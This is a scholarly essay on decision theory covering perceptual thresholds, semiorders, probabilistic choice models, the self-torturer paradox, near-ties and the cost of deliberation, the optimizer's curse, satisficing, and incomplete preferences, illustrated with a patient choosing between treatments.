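Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that preferences over a finite set of options meet these conditions if and only if some utility function with a fixed threshold represents them. Such a function satisfies the third condition because w leads y by more than 2δ, so no fourth option can be within δ of both. It also satisfies the second. If x has at least as much utility as z, then w beats x and therefore also z. If z has more utility than x, then y beats z and therefore also x.

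### Too close to call or hard to compare

The first section used transitivity to argue that the patient's gap isn't indifference, but a threshold theorist can reject that argument. She may be indifferent and have a large threshold. If partial relief is worth 0.45 and her threshold is just under 0.15, she will prefer S to a 30% chance of cure, prefer a 60% chance to S, and have no preference between S and any chance from 35% to 55%. This matches everything she said about S.

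She prefers a 55% chance of cure to a 45% chance, and a 45% chance to a 35% chance, because only the probability differs. A threshold of almost 0.15 would eliminate both preferences. No other fixed threshold works either, because her preferences violate the third condition. It requires her to prefer the 55% chance to S or S to the 35% chance, and she has neither preference.

Options that differ on several dimensions often break this rule. A tenant can rank the same flat at three different rents, yet be unable to rank any of the three offers against a flat in another town. If the other flat were merely too close in value to tell apart from these offers, then with a large enough gap between the lowest and highest rents, the tenant would have to rank it below the cheapest offer or above the most expensive one.

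*A survey on non conventional Preference Modeling*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, describes a more flexible model, the interval order, in which x is preferred to y when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a threshold that depends on y. Interval orders need to satisfy only the first two conditions. If S has a utility of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.28, and gambles on a cure have thresholds near zero, the model reproduces all the comparisons so far.

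But the patient also prefers S to a weaker version of S with only a 95% chance of partial relief, and she prefers a 45% chance of cure to a 35% chance. The second condition requires her to prefer either S to the 35% chance of cure, or the 45% chance of cure to the weaker version of S. Her answers show neither preference, so no threshold, fixed or variable, can represent her preferences.

Tsoukiàs and Vincke therefore treat indifference and incomparability as separate relations. They also describe partial semiorders, which allow for both thresholds and incomparability. If x is preferred to y in a partial semiorder, then u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than the threshold, but a difference that large does not imply a preference. A doctor who knows only the utility function and the threshold can't tell which large differences reflect preferences. She also has to find out how large the threshold is,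 and Tsoukiàs and Vincke note that how to do this is still an open question.

### Counting noticeable steps

When a person's preferences form a semiorder, the threshold provides a unit of measurement. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, explain why the utility function is then almost cardinal. Suppose the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than four thresholds but no more than five, and the utility of y exceeds that of z by more than one but no more than two. Every function that represents the same preferences with the same threshold gives the same counts, so the gap between x and y is larger than the gap between y and z in all of them. The functions can differ only in how they distribute utility within a single threshold-sized step.

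This way of measuring utility requires neither gambles nor questions about strength of preference, but it assumes that every just noticeable step is equally important. Suppose a patient can distinguish 12 steps of improvement between no relief and partial relief, and 8 more between partial relief and a cure. Counting steps puts partial relief 60% of the way from no relief to a cure. She may still care more about the last 8 steps, which would let her return to work. The count also doesn't imply that she would give up guaranteed partial relief for a 60% chance of a cure.

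Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just noticeable increments of pleasure should count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa derive a version of his proposal from an axiom they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. So society must respect her preferences and ignore any change to her goods that she can't notice. Mainly because of this second requirement, Consistency and some technical assumptions imply that society should add up people's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold, at least when comparing allocations that differ by whole numbers of just noticeable steps.

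The result fits some common moral views. A starving person notices an extra dollar's worth of bread, while someone who spends $500 a day probably won't notice a 501st dollar, so a dollar counts for more when it goes to the first person. But the result can seem unfair. Suppose we must divide an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and someone who can hardly taste the difference. Counting steps gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have a refined palate only because he could afford to develop one.

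Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the calculation should include the future. If drinking good wine now would teach the other person to appreciate it, giving her some may increase the total number of noticeable steps. This is a good reply when tastes can be trained, but it doesn't help someone who will only ever notice large differences, and whose interests would therefore receive less weight in every decision.

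### Distances from choice frequencies

Near the threshold, people don't choose consistently. Someone who compares two similar cups many times may pick the less sweet one on 60% of occasions. Psychologists usually set the just noticeable difference at the point where a person identifies the larger stimulus 75% of the time, but they could choose another percentage. As Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, notes, Luce himself proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s. His second theory concerns the probability of each choice, and for pairs of options it gives the same formula as a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952:

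P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

If someone picks x over y with probability P, we can calculate the difference in utility between x and y as ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose a drinker picks cup A over cup B 75% of the time, and cup B over cup C 90% of the time. The difference between A and B is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the difference between B and C is ln 9, or about 2.20, which is twice as large. Together they add up to 3.30, so the model predicts that he will pick A over C about 96% of the time, which we can test.

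Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In its simplest form, each option's value fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. With the same percentages, this model gives differences of 0.67 and 1.28, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 2, and predicts that the person will choose A over C 97% of the time. The two models nearly agree here, but the exact differences depend on the distribution one assumes for the fluctuations.

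These models have no sharp threshold. If the drinker picks each cup over the next 51% of the time, each step is only 0.04 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but 28 steps are enough for him to pick the better cup 75% of the time. We would need about 10,000 comparisons of two neighbouring cups for a rate of 51% to be two standard errors above chance.

Both calculations assume that choices are equally noisy for every pair of options, so that only the difference in utility affects the percentages. This is doubtful when some pairs are much easier to compare than others. Suppose patients who face the choice repeatedly pick S over G 60% of the time, but pick S without a small fee over S with the fee 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives utility differences of 0.41 and 4.60, which implies that waiving the fee matters 11 times as much as the difference between S and G. It also predicts that patients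 will pick S without the fee over G more than 99% of the time. Patients probably choose to avoid the fee so consistently because anyone can see that paying less for the same treatment is better.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) addresses this by adding a measure of distance between options. The choice probability depends on the utility difference divided by the distance, so even a small utility difference can produce near-certain choices if the options are otherwise alike. The paper proves that the model has a single testable implication, called moderate transitivity. Roughly, if someone picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, they must pick x over z at least as often as the lower of those two rates. The model is more realistic, but a choice frequency no longer determines a utility difference unless we also know the distance.

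We also need to ask people which option they prefer, rather than whether they can tell the options apart. *Comparisons vs. Preferences* distinguishes judging which of two coffees is sweeter from saying which one you prefer. Someone whose ideal is three cubes of sugar can easily taste the difference between two cubes and four, yet like both equally. Counting the noticeable steps in sweetness between them would measure how well she can taste but wouldn't tell us which coffee she prefers.

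### A test that allows for near misses

Economists rarely see someone make the same choice hundreds of times. Dziewulski (2022), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, shows how to test for imperfect discrimination with only a few choices from different menus. His model allows a person to choose x if, for every other available option y,

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y).

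In other words, x may be worse than y, but only by as much as y's threshold allows.

A scaled-up version of one of his examples shows how the test works. A shopper has £6 a week for fruit. In the first week, apples cost £1 a kilo and pears cost £2, and she buys 3 kilos of pears. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys 2 kilos of each. She could have afforded the mixed basket in the first week, when it cost exactly £6. In the second week the 3 kilos of pears would have cost only £3, so she could have bought more pears than that and some apples too.

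If more of both fruits is always better, her second choice shows that she strictly prefers the mixed basket to the pears. But if she maximises utility exactly, her first choice shows that the pears are at least as good. Dziewulski treats only the strict comparison as reliable. He proves that, under a mild technical condition, some utility function with thresholds fits a person's choices if and only if the strict comparisons don't form a cycle. Such a function fits the shopper's choices because they contain only one strict comparison, which can't form a cycle. We can conclude that she prefers the mixed basket and that, in the first week, the pears were close enough for her to choose them.

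The argument for that conclusion has two steps. Let x be the basket she chose in the second week, y the pears, and z an affordable basket with more of both fruits than y.

1. She chose x when z was available, so u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ(z).
2. She would never choose y over z, which is plainly better, so u(z) − δ(z) > u(y).

Therefore u(x) > u(y). Her choices could also have failed the test. If she had started the first week with £7 and bought 3.5 kilos of pears, the mixed basket would have left her with £1 to spare. Each basket would then be strictly better than the other, and no threshold could explain her choices.

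The researcher has to decide what counts as plainly better, and people may miss differences that seem obvious on paper. Dziewulski cites an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which 90% of subjects said they wanted to obey first-order stochastic dominance when choosing lotteries, and 85% of those subjects then violated it at least once. The researcher can relax the test by requiring, for example, 10% more of some fruit before a basket counts as plainly better, but more data will then pass it.

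Dziewulski interprets u as the shopper's true preferences, which her choices only approximate. The test can't confirm this interpretation. He accepts that the unreliable comparisons may instead result from vague judgement or from options she can't compare, in which case she may have no precise utility function to recover.

### The self-torturer

Ignoring small differences can lead to disaster when they accumulate. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was. He then either keeps his current setting or advances by one and receives $10,000. He can never undo an advance.

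Every week, he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he gets $10,000 and can't feel any extra pain. But at setting 1,000 he will have $10 million and be in such agony that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. White (2017) gives a more familiar version about whether to eat a doughnut today. One doughnut brings definite pleasure and no harm worth worrying about, and the same is true tomorrow.

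The man prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. His strict preferences therefore form a cycle, so they are not a semiorder. The cycle arises because he ignores differences in pain below a threshold but counts every dollar.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that a cycle like this need not be irrational. His example is Fred, who can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. Fred likes the more expensive dishes better, and an extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. In Baumann's illustrative numbers, spending an extra $2 lowers Fred's utility by 0.001, while spending an extra $4 lowers it by 0.799. He regards perceptual thresholds as an extreme case, in which the smallest difference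 does not matter at all.

Baumann's explanation shows how Fred can reach these preferences without being confused about any single comparison. But he can't use them to choose a meal, because for each dish on the menu there is another he likes better. He also values the same money in two ways, since the saltimbocca costs him an extra $4 whether he thinks of it as one sum or as two lots of $2.

Quinn advises the man to pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when he gets there, he will still prefer to stop after one more setting. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in the book *Paradox Lost*, instead denies that every advance is worth taking. Pain can increase by an amount that introspection can't detect, and this increase can outweigh a benefit that the man can detect.

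Suppose, for example, that each payment is worth 1 unit of utility to him, and the pain at setting n lowers his utility by 0.003n² units. At setting 1,000 he has gained 1,000 units from the money and lost 3,000 to pain. His best stopping point is 167, because each advance up to there adds less than 1 unit of pain and each later advance adds more than 1. He can't feel the difference between 167 and 168, but he can use the weekly trials to compare settings 0, 100 and 200 and estimate how fast the pain grows.

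He doesn't have to stop at exactly 167. Suppose he ignores differences in overall utility of 5 units or less. If he compares each setting with the best one on the whole dial, he can safely stop anywhere from 126 to 207. But if he compares each setting only with the next, he never finds a difference large enough to make him stop. Even the last advance, from 999 to 1,000, lowers his overall utility by only 4.997 units. Ignoring such small differences at every step can therefore lead him to a ruinous setting.

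### Whether unnoticed losses count

This solution assumes that pain increases between two settings that feel the same. Many people find that hard to accept, because pain is a feeling. In *Quality Precision*, a LessWrong post, Ben (2025) discusses the same problem using ice cream as an example. He imagines that normal ice cream gives 100 units of enjoyment. A person can tell 100 from 80 in a single test, but would need hundreds of blind tests to tell 100 from 99. We can either give a million people ice cream worth 100 units each or give a million and one people ice cream worth 99 units each.

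The first option produces 100,000,000 units in total and the second 99,000,099, so the first is ahead by almost a million. But the second gives one more person ice cream, and none of the others can tell that theirs is worse. Ben is drawn to both answers. Noticeable differences are made up of unnoticeable ones, which suggests that each small loss is real. On the other hand, enjoyment happens in the mind, and if the mind can't detect a difference, perhaps there isn't one. He leans towards the first option, partly because he has sometimes realised that he'd had a painful migraine for over an hour before noticing it.

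Some differences in enjoyment exist even though people don't notice them. "Exactly as enjoyable as" is a transitive relation, although "can't be told apart from" is not. So if every ice cream were exactly as enjoyable as the one a unit below it, ice cream worth 100 units would be exactly as enjoyable as ice cream worth nothing. At least some of the unnoticed steps must therefore change how much a person enjoys the ice cream. These changes can go unnoticed because noticing that one scoop is slightly worse than another requires an accurate memory of the other, while enjoying a scoop requires only the experience of eating it.

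The argument doesn't show that every step matters equally. A person's enjoyment might stay the same for nine steps and then fall by 10 units on the tenth. If different people's falls are spread evenly across the steps, lowering the quality by one unit takes 10 units of enjoyment from each of 100,000 people and none from the rest. The total loss is still a million units. One could also deny that enjoyment has exact degrees, in which case there may be no fact about whether two neighbouring scoops are exactly as enjoyable as each other.

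Some commenters on the post suggest that the loss would show up in a large enough group. Joachim Bartosik treats the units as Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results with a formula like Bradley and Terry's. An advantage of one Elo point means winning 50.14% of the time, so among a million people, about 2,800 more would pick the better ice cream than the worse one. But on that scale people would pick 100 over 90 only 51.4% of the time, and Ben says the probability is high. If "high" means 90%, people would pick 100 over 99 about 55.5% of the time, and about 109,000 more in a million would pick the better ice cream. That rate fits Ben's estimate that detecting the difference would take hundreds of tests.

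These numbers show that the difference affects what people choose, but they don't show how much a loss matters to someone who eats one scoop and never compares it with another.

The reply that small losses add up is strongest when the same person bears all of them. In another of Ben's examples, an ice cream manufacturer switches to a cheaper sweetener, then a new preservative, then a vanilla substitute, and so on until the quality drops from 100 to 90. No customer notices any single change, but nearly everyone can tell the result from a rival's ice cream at 100. In the choice between a million people and a million and one, each person loses one unit once, and nobody notices a loss. To conclude that the first option is better, we also have to assume that we can add losses across people and weigh the sum against one person's gain.

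There is still a reason not to ignore unnoticed losses just because they fall on different people. Argenziano and Gilboa consider a scheme in which everyone gives one cent to the same person, who becomes rich while nobody else notices the loss. If society approved every such scheme, it could make each person the recipient in turn. Everyone would then have paid as much as they received, so society would be back where it started after a series of supposed improvements. Their Consistency axiom avoids this problem because it applies only when a change leaves everyone else's goods unchanged.

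The patient faces a similar danger if she ignores leads of 0.1 or less. She could swap S for G, then G for a 35% chance of cure, then that for a 30% chance. At the midpoint of her range, each treatment is 0.05 worse than the one it replaces, which is within her margin. But she has already said she prefers S to a 30% chance of cure. As long as S remains available, she should compare each new offer with S, and not only with the treatment she accepted last.

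## Near-ties and the cost of finding the best option

People also ignore differences they could detect if they tried, because finding the best option takes time and effort. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) argues that ignoring them is often rational, and that the usual instruction to maximise expected utility is wrong about which choices are permissible.

### A shelf of chickpeas

His example is David, who has stopped at a supermarket to buy a can of chickpeas. The argument has three premises:

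1. If David must maximise expected utility, he may take any of several cans only if they have exactly the same expected utility.
2. The cans almost never have exactly the same expected utility. One is slightly easier to reach, another has a small dent, and a third has a faded label, which suggests that it is older. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the dent matters is enough to break a tie.
3. David may rationally take any can that he can easily reach and that isn't obviously damaged.

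So strict maximisation forbids some permissible choices. Weatherson adds that even if two cans tied exactly, David could hardly know it, though he easily knows that he may take either.

A defender of strict maximisation could reject the third premise. On this view, David makes a mistake if he takes the slightly worse can, but the mistake is too small for anyone to blame him. The view is consistent, but it implies that almost everyone who buys chickpeas makes a mistake.

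Weatherson's other argument is that trying to maximise expected utility can reduce a person's utility, because finding the best option takes time. Suppose the best can is worth a hundredth of a cent more to David than the nearest one, and he needs a minute to find it. If his minute is worth more than that, searching leaves him worse off, and he could have predicted this.

Weatherson also considers studies in which people who try to get the best of everything are less happy with what they get. In one, graduates who searched this way for jobs earned higher salaries but were less satisfied. He doesn't rely on these findings, partly because there was no difference when maximisers were distinguished from everyone else in another way. His argument about the drawbacks of searching holds without them, since a minute spent inspecting cans is a loss whether or not it also makes David unhappy.

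### Counting the cost of thinking

A maximiser can reply that Weatherson has described David's options too narrowly. David can grab the nearest can or search the shelf for the best one, and searching takes time and effort. Once we account for that, grabbing the nearest can has the higher expected utility, so a maximiser would grab it like everyone else. Weatherson traces this idea to a 1921 footnote by the economist Frank Knight, who wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

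But David now has to work out how much searching is worthwhile, and that also takes effort. The economist John Conlisk, whom Weatherson quotes, described the resulting regress in 1996. Call the original problem P, and let F(P) be the problem of solving P while taking account of the cost of deliberation. Solving F(P) also takes deliberation, so we need a third problem that accounts for that, then a fourth, and so on. According to *Cognitive Economics*, working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than making the decision.

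Conlisk thought we could safely ignore the later problems because they are so convoluted. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying, since a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences. He instead stops the regress at F(P) by holding that David is rational if he follows the procedure that best solves F(P), even if he has never worked out that it does. David needs good habits rather than a calculation, so no further problem arises.

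Weatherson gives several reasons for accepting this. One is that anyone who follows rules must follow some of them without deriving them from other rules. He also cites the artificial intelligence researcher Stuart Russell, who asks how we should design an agent with limited computing power. We would give it rules that work well, even if it couldn't prove that they do.

His main reason is that expected utility theory already makes a similar allowance for limited information. Under the theory, people should do what is best given the information they have, and they aren't at fault for failing to pick the option that turns out best. Weatherson sees no reason to allow for limited information but not for limited computing power. A similar regress threatens both allowances, because someone with limited information may also be unsure what she knows or what her own utility function is. Few theorists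 conclude from this that we should judge her by how things turn out.

In practice, David can assume that every can that looks sound is safe. He knows that this isn't strictly true, but a more accurate picture wouldn't help him choose. He also buys milk and eggs, which cost the same as the chickpeas. He checks the date on the milk because it is printed in large type, and opens the egg carton because eggs often crack and looking takes a second. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be, compared with the effort of checking. A mistake would be equally bad for all three items, so David checks some and not others because the likelihood of a mistake and the effort of checking differ.

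One might object that the problem with ties returns, because two procedures are no more likely to tie exactly than two cans are. Weatherson can reply that David has to choose the best procedure, not the best can. If the best procedure is to take whichever sound can comes to hand, it doesn't specify a can, so David may take any can it leads him to.

This answer is more convincing as a standard for judging people than as advice. David has bought hundreds of cans, so he has had plenty of chances to develop good habits. A patient who chooses a treatment only once has no such habits, so she or her doctor needs at least a rough estimate of what she could gain from further thought.

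### A small estimate or a small difference

At the midpoint of the patient's range, S leads G by only 0.05, but its true lead could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.20. The doctor therefore doesn't know that S and G are nearly equally good, whereas David knows this about all the sound cans.

As the discussion of waiting noted, a doctor with a uniform belief would give up at most about 0.017 for the patient to learn her value for partial relief before choosing. Learning it helps her only if it makes her switch from S to G, which has a probability of 1/3, and in those cases G is better by 0.05 on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.017, equivalent to an extra 1.7 percentage points on her chance of a cure.

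Suppose she has chosen G, and the pharmacy stocks two brands of the drug. Their chances of cure are known to differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, but nobody knows which is better. If she treats all differences in that range as equally likely, she picks the worse brand half the time, which lowers the chance of cure by 0.0005 on average when it happens. Finding out first which brand is better would therefore raise the chance of cure by 0.00025 on average, or one extra cure for every 4,000 patients.

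The table adds two more comparisons, with the same uniform belief about partial relief.

| Choice | Estimated lead of the first option | Possible lead | Value of settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S or a 40% chance of cure (G) | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.20 | 0.017 |
| S or a 45% chance of cure | 0 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| S or a 31% chance of cure | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| One brand or the other | 0 | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.00025 |

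The estimated lead is a poor guide to whether a choice deserves more thought. The lead is zero for both the 45% chance of cure and the two brands, but settling the first choice is worth 150 times as much. The 31% chance is estimated to be far behind S and is not worth investigating, because S is unlikely to be the wrong choice and little would be lost if it were. Only the choice between brands is a near-tie, meaning that the options are known to differ very little in value.

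The figures for S depend on the uniform belief and the assumption that the patient has a definite value to discover. The conclusion about the brands is safer, because her regret from taking the wrong one can't exceed 0.001, whatever anyone believes about them.

Even a near-tie can be worth settling if the same choice affects enough people. A hospital choosing which brand to stock for 10,000 patients would gain an average of 2.5 cures by first finding out which works better. For one patient, the gain would probably be too small to justify an hour of research.

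### Reading estimates too literally

Suppose a clinic's software contains 0.399 as the patient's value for partial relief. It will recommend G, whose expected utility is 0.40. If the value is 0.401 instead, it will recommend S. To justify either entry, the patient would have to tell a 39.9% chance of cure from a 40.1% chance when comparing each with partial relief, which few people can do. *Precision May Harm* (Horan, Manzini and Mariotti, 2018) cites experiments on "imprecision intervals", in which someone may be confident that a lottery is worth between $3 and $5 but unwilling to give a more exact figure.

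The switch does little harm if partial relief is worth about 0.4 to the patient, because the two treatments are then about equally good. But someone may read the software's recommendation as evidence that G is better. Her value could be as high as 0.6, which would make G worse by 0.20. The software would be more helpful if it reported that the recommendation changes at 0.4, so that she could consider whether her value is above or below that.

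An adviser makes a different mistake by taking the highest of several value estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is correct on average. An option can come first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their examples and proves the general result, which follows from three facts:

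1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is truly best.
2. The truly best option's estimate is correct on average.
3. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the truly best option's.

The chosen option's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value. If all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average by 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Suppose ten treatments are all worth 0.45 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The doctor's estimate for the chosen treatment will average about 0.53.

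The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, they explained that an error in their simulation had made the overestimate look too small (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. In that case, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

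The problem is also smaller when the same error affects several options. If the doctor overestimates the value of partial relief, she overestimates every treatment likely to provide it, so the error has little effect on which of those treatments ranks first. It does affect a comparison between S and G, because G's value doesn't depend on partial relief.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's solution is Bayesian. Before seeing the estimates, the adviser describes how good the options are likely to be (the prior) and how accurate the estimates are likely to be. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the prior, and chooses the option with the highest revised value. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve and are independent across options, the revised value is

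prior average + k × (estimate − prior average), where k = t² / (t² + s²).

Here t is the spread the adviser expects in the true values, and s is the standard error of the estimate. A noisy estimate has a small k, so it moves most of the way back to the prior average. Suppose the doctor expects treatments of this kind to be worth about 0.45, with a spread of 0.05, and her estimates have a standard error of 0.05. Then k is one half, and an estimate of 0.53 becomes 0.49.

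If all the options have the same prior and the same standard error, the correction lowers the winner's estimated value without changing which option wins. It can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of those labels is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

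It therefore matters whether the adviser wants to know which option is best or how good it is. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study organisations that test several treatments in an experiment and adopt the one with the best results. They point out that the loss from choosing wrongly depends only on which treatment is adopted, not on its predicted value. In their simulations, adopting the treatment with the highest average was the best way to limit this loss whenever the treatments really differed, but no method of correcting the predicted value was best in every case. A patient choosing between two treatments may need only the right ranking, while a hospital deciding whether a new treatment justifies its price also needs an accurate value.

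The correction also requires a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the adviser would get one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that the results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so after selecting a winner. Past trials can provide a reasonable prior for a drug's chance of success, but it is harder to see what could provide one for the value this patient places on partial relief. A doctor who averages over a well-founded belief about that value is already using a revised estimate and has nothing further to correct, but one who treats a single hurried answer as exact is open to the winner's curse.

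### When finer judgement makes things worse

Horan, Manzini and Mariotti show that being able to tell smaller differences apart always improves people's choices when they perceive the value of each option correctly, but may not when they perceive it with error.

In their example, a referee compares two papers submitted to a journal. Paper A deserves a score of 5 and paper B a score of 3. The referee always perceives B correctly, but has a 10% chance of perceiving A as a 2. A referee who notices every difference will rank B above A 10% of the time. A second referee makes the same errors but can't distinguish scores one point apart, so he reports a tie whenever he perceives A as a 2. If the editor settles ties by tossing a coin, she accepts the wrong paper only 5% of the time.

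Suppose someone treats all perceived leads of up to σ as ties and decides ties at random. If he raises σ slightly, he also decides at random when the perceived lead is just above the old σ. This helps him if most of his judgements in those cases favoured the worse option, and harms him if most favoured the better one. In the example, the only one-point lead the referee ever perceives is a mistake, so treating it as a tie helps him.

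Horan and colleagues also find that finer discrimination is generally beneficial when the errors are symmetric or have the same distribution for both options, so their result doesn't support a general policy of ignoring small leads. The patient would benefit from such a policy only if small apparent leads usually pointed to the wrong treatment, perhaps because the clinic's questions occasionally make people badly undervalue partial relief. She could also treat a small lead as a reason to ask another question, which the editor in the referee example doesn't do.

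### Picking, and settling for enough

People still have to take something when they have no further reason to favor one option, or when finding one isn't worth the effort. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which people do when they are strictly indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a row of Campbell's soup cans, and observes that life in commercial societies would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

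Picking is a separate step from working out which option is best. Weatherson imagines a man offered several $10 notes and told to take one. The man may know that they all have the same utility and still not know which to take.

David isn't strictly indifferent, since one of the cans is probably slightly better than the rest. He can still pick one, because he has a good reason not to look for reasons to favour any of them. The patient can pick between the two brands for the same reason. But she isn't indifferent between S and G, and she has no guarantee that the difference between them is small. She may still have to take one without a decisive reason, but it would be misleading to tell her that it hardly matters which.

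Satisficing, a related idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. In 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour is compatible with the information and computing power it actually has. Some writers use "satisficing" to mean that the agent sets a fixed level and takes the first option that reaches it. Weatherson uses it for any way of choosing that is sensitive to the costs of searching and deliberating.

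An obvious objection to the fixed-level version is that settling for less needs a reason. Suppose the patient will accept any treatment worth at least 0.42, and S with a small fee is worth 0.45, so it passes. If the hospital also offers S without the fee, and she can see both offers at once, she has no reason to pay the fee. The level gives her a reason to stop searching, but it doesn't justify taking the worse of two options she has already compared.

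The cost of searching can supply the missing reason and determine the level. Suppose each specialist the patient visits offers one treatment, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and each visit costs her 0.01. If her best offer so far is x, the next offer will beat it with probability (0.6 − x)/0.3, and when it does, it will be better by (0.6 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from another visit is therefore (0.6 − x)²/0.6. This equals the cost of the visit when x is about 0.52, so she should accept the first treatment worth at least that much. If a visit cost only 0.001, she should hold out for about 0.58.

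Ben-Haim describes a version of satisficing that guards against errors in the estimates. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value, and the method favours the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error and still meet that minimum. Suppose one treatment has an estimate of 0.50 with a typical error of 0.05, and another has 0.48 with a typical error of 0.02. If the patient needs at least 0.42, the first can withstand an error of 1.6 times its typical size and the second an error of 3 times, so the method favours the second. If she needs 0.475, the multiples are 0.5 and 0.25, and it favours the first. The method doesn't require a prior, but its advice depends on the minimum, so she needs a reason for the one she sets.

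### When a tolerance is safe

A tolerance rule treats any option within a certain margin of the best as good enough. For a single choice, the rule is safe if the agent knows that the true difference is within the margin and the gain from finding the better option wouldn't justify the search. An estimated difference within the margin isn't enough, as the choice between S and G showed.

The expected loss also depends on how the agent picks. If the patient tosses a coin between the two brands, her expected loss is 0.00025. If a sales representative knows which brand is worse and always steers her towards it, her expected loss doubles to 0.0005. That is still trivial for one choice, but anyone who knows her margin can exploit it every time she chooses.

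A tolerance rule can fail through repeated concessions even if each one is harmless, as it did for the self-torturer. If the patient swaps treatments n times and loses up to m each time, she can lose up to n × m in total. Comparing each new offer with the best treatment available protects her only while she can still go back to the old ones. If each swap is final, the best remaining treatment gets worse as her own does. She should then keep a running total of what she has given up since the start and refuse any swap that would take it above m.

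The same problem can arise across unrelated choices. Over a year, the patient might make 50 small decisions about brands, doses and appointment times, and accept an option up to 0.002 below the best each time. If the losses add up, they could reach 0.10, as much as she could lose by wrongly choosing S over G. To keep her total loss to at most 0.02, she would need a margin of 0.0004 for each decision, or a larger margin for decisions that are hard to investigate and none for those she can check easily.

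## Is there a precise preference to be found?

Estimating the patient's value for partial relief, or how useful it would be to learn that value, makes sense only if she has one. There may be nothing more to know about her preferences than the doctor has already learned from her answers. Philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument, and economists have looked for missing preferences in laboratory experiments.

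### An improvement that settles nothing

The philosophers Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang each gave a version of the best-known argument for missing preferences. In Raz's example, someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, slightly better pay for lawyers would make her prefer law, but many people in her position would still prefer neither.

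For the patient, let G⁺ be a treatment like G but with a 45% chance of cure instead of 40%. The argument has four premises:

1. She prefers neither S nor G to the other.
2. She prefers G⁺ to G.
3. She doesn't prefer G⁺ to S.
4. If she were indifferent between S and G, she would prefer G⁺ to S, because she prefers G⁺ to G.

The last two premises imply that she isn't indifferent between S and G. Since she doesn't prefer either, her preferences are incomplete. The change only has to be one she recognises as an improvement. It doesn't have to be small, although a small one makes the third premise easier to believe.

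Anyone who thinks the patient's preferences are complete has to reject a premise. A threshold theorist rejects the fourth, because indifference isn't transitive when people ignore differences below a threshold. But, as the discussion of semiorders showed, no threshold attached to single options fits the patient's answers. We could give each pair of options its own threshold, but that would only record how hard the pair is to compare. It wouldn't justify a doctor in using one number and dismissing any advantage below the threshold as too small to matter.

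### A preference she doesn't know

Another reply is that the patient has a preference but doesn't know it. If partial relief is worth 0.5 to her, she prefers S to both G and G⁺, and the first premise is false. If it is worth 0.42, she prefers S to G and G⁺ to S, and the first and third premises are both false. Her hesitation made both premises look true, but on this view it shows only that she can't tell which option she prefers.

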